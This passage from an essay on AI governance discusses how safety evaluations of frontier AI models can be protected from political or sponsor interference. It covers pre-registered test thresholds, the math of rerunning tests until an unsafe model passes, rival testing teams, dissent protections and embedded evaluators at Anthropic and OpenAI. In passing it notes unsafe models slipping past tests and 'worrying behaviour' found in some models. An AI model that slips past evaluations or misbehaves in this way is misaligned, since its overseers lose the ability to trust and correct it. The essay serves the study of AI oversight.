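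Leadership seems to have mattered more than the text of the policy. Every agency analysed had a policy, but 60 per cent of respondents at the EPA named the influence of political appointees as a top barrier to science-based decisions, compared with 10 per cent at the Food and Drug Administration, whose commissioner many scientists trusted. So few people replied that the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the gap is large.

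A later survey by Desikan and Carter, *Getting Science Back on Track* (2023), found improvements over earlier administrations, which they credited to President Biden's stronger policies. They wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and the survey can't separate the effect of new rules from that of a new president who wanted them followed. In 2024 the group still found serious gaps in how agencies carried out the rules.

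### What the "gold standard" order changed

On 23 May 2025 Trump signed the White House order *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, which replaced Biden's approach. Much of it is unobjectionable. It calls for science that is reproducible, open about uncertainty and subject to unbiased peer review, and it directs agencies to publish the data and models behind influential findings. It also temporarily returned agencies to the integrity policies of January 2021. Harvard EELP's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2025) records that the EPA replaced its January 2025 policy with the 2012 version that August, so its staff still had an integrity policy, though an older one.

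The important change is who enforces the rules. Each agency head must assign a "senior appointee", usually someone the president chose, to judge alleged violations. This person can have scientific information corrected and refer employees for discipline, and may, but need not, consult scientific experts when setting up the process. Unless another law applies, there is no other way to pursue a complaint. FABBS's *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025), a statement from a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, objects that the order contains nothing about preventing political interference before findings come out. That is slightly too strong, since the order does tell agencies to protect employees who raise alternative scientific opinions. But if an appointee interferes, a scientist must complain to another appointee.

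Nosek (2025) warns in *Science becomes trustworthy by constantly questioning itself* that an official can use the order's list of standards to disqualify any study he dislikes, because hardly any single study meets all of them. Grimes describes the opposite case, in which Kennedy called a government report on children's health "gold standard" science even though some of the papers it cited did not exist.

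Two of the order's clauses would matter especially for AGI. Under the first, agencies should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" scenarios only where the law requires it or the scenarios are otherwise relevant. Most of the serious dangers in AI safety have uncertain probability, so a hostile official could call almost any warning overly precautionary. The second lets the agency head decide whether the order applies to national security work, which would almost certainly include an AGI project. Both implications for AGI are inferences from the text, and nobody has yet used either clause against a finding about an AI model.

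### Fixing the test in advance

To stop a sponsor from choosing the pass mark after seeing the results, the project can write down the tests, pass marks and consequences beforehand. *Gold standard research*, an article on medical studies, similarly recommends that researchers register each clinical study and its analysis plan before collecting data.

The plan must also specify how many times testers may run each test. If a test catches an unsafe model 80 per cent of the time, the model has a 20 per cent chance of passing. If the sponsor may order up to three runs and keep the first passing result, and the runs are independent, that chance rises to 49 per cent without anyone altering a result or moving a threshold.

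Hastings-Woodhouse would also require the developers' technical staff to present a reasoned case that the risk was acceptably low before each stage, such as training a model or connecting it to new systems. Nuclear regulation similarly requires a reactor's designers to show that a large core meltdown is expected less than once in 10,000 years. If the evidence was inconclusive, the project would stop, so a sponsor would gain nothing by cutting the testers' budget. But she admits that nobody can yet make a complete case of this kind for models much more advanced than today's. A strict rule would therefore cause long pauses, and a sponsor in a race would be tempted to repeal it. Fixed thresholds cannot prevent repeal, but they can make it visible if the law requires the government to publish any change.

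### Separate paymasters and rival teams

Control of appointments and budgets is harder to block, because every executive agency answers to the president. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress give a civilian board of technical experts the legal power to approve or forbid the most important steps. Congress has separated builders from inspectors before, when in 1974 it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. A board protects findings only if the president cannot dismiss its members for an unwelcome vote, and that limit on dismissal would probably face a challenge in court.

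A second team can repeat the tests, which is how Stubbe checked Lysenko's claims about grafting. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models and published both sets of results. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic judged two OpenAI models at least as well behaved as its own and found worrying behaviour in two others, especially related to misuse.

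Suppose two teams each miss 20 per cent of unsafe models and wrongly flag 10 per cent of safe ones. If their errors are independent and a warning from either team counts, together they miss only 4 per cent of unsafe models but wrongly flag 19 per cent of safe ones. But two teams that use the same tests will tend to miss the same dangers. In a single national project they might also share a boss, who could reverse both warnings. The second team therefore needs a different employer and its own tests, and the project's head must not be able to withdraw its access to the model.

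### Dissent, legislators and foreign inspectors

Protections for dissent are meant to keep employees from being fired for disagreeing. Hastings-Woodhouse considers the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure a good model. An employee who disagrees on a technical question can take the disagreement to a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, and can appeal. She suggests letting a representative speak for the employee, who could then stay anonymous. She would also let any technician briefly halt a training run, but require approval from someone more senior for a longer halt.

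According to a federal office she cites, it is "untested" whether existing statutes protect an employee who uses such a channel. The law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", but early evidence about an AI system is seldom that specific. She therefore favours protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely.

When the evidence is secret, someone outside the executive branch needs access to it. Members of Congress who can read classified reports could compare a public "safe" verdict with the evidence and hold up funding if the two did not match. They could not easily tell voters what they found, however. Starting in 2011, Senator Ron Wyden warned in guarded terms that the government was interpreting a surveillance law in a way that would shock the public, but most people learned what he meant only when Edward Snowden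 leaked documents in 2013. Legislators from the president's party may also prefer not to examine the evidence.

The sponsor could not appoint, promote or dismiss foreign inspectors. That makes them the strongest check in principle, but they are also the least likely in practice because a government racing for AGI would fear that they were spies. Inspectors from a rival state would also have reasons to exaggerate a danger. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests developing ways to verify limits on AI with controls built into the chips, which might reveal how much computing a project uses without exposing the model. These controls could confirm that a country had paused training, but they would provide little evidence about whether a finished model was safe. Joint testing with an ally looks more realistic, though an ally that depends on the project for access may be reluctant to offend the people running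 it.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work inside the companies with access like an employee's. This would improve on testing a finished model, because evaluators could study how training had shaped its behaviour. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

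As late as 5 October, however, Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with decided their own conclusions and what to publish. It reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said that it removed only confidential information and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

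Financial ties between evaluators and AI companies are another problem. Anthropic will pay its first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An open letter from evaluators, signed by more than 200 researchers, says that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

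On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. The AI commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice but argues that the terms fall well short of the September promise. The projects are short pilots without access to the company's internal messaging. One evaluator, Transluce, cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

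Apollo Research, which has six people working at OpenAI for four months, has better terms. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask for a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something that Apollo learned from employees, Apollo can report the refusal.

Even friendly arrangements can soften a report, without any threat from the company. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but they told Reuters that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting evaluators after future incidents had affected how they drafted and redacted the report.

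Under state control, embedded evaluators might see more, because a government could order full access and would have fewer trade secrets to protect from competitors. But the evaluators would probably be able to disclose less, since they would need security clearances and publishing a forbidden passage could be a crime instead of a breach of contract, as it is now. They could no longer compare terms between companies or turn to another developer for income if one shut them out. The chief executives' promises would not bind the government, so evaluators would have only the rights that the law gave them.

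Apollo's right to report that something is missing is probably the most useful one to preserve. A law could require every published safety report to mark what officials removed and state whether the evaluators think the cuts change the conclusion. It could also require that cleared members of Congress receive the complete version. The government could still keep dangerous details secret, but it would be harder for it to present an edited conclusion as the evaluators' own.
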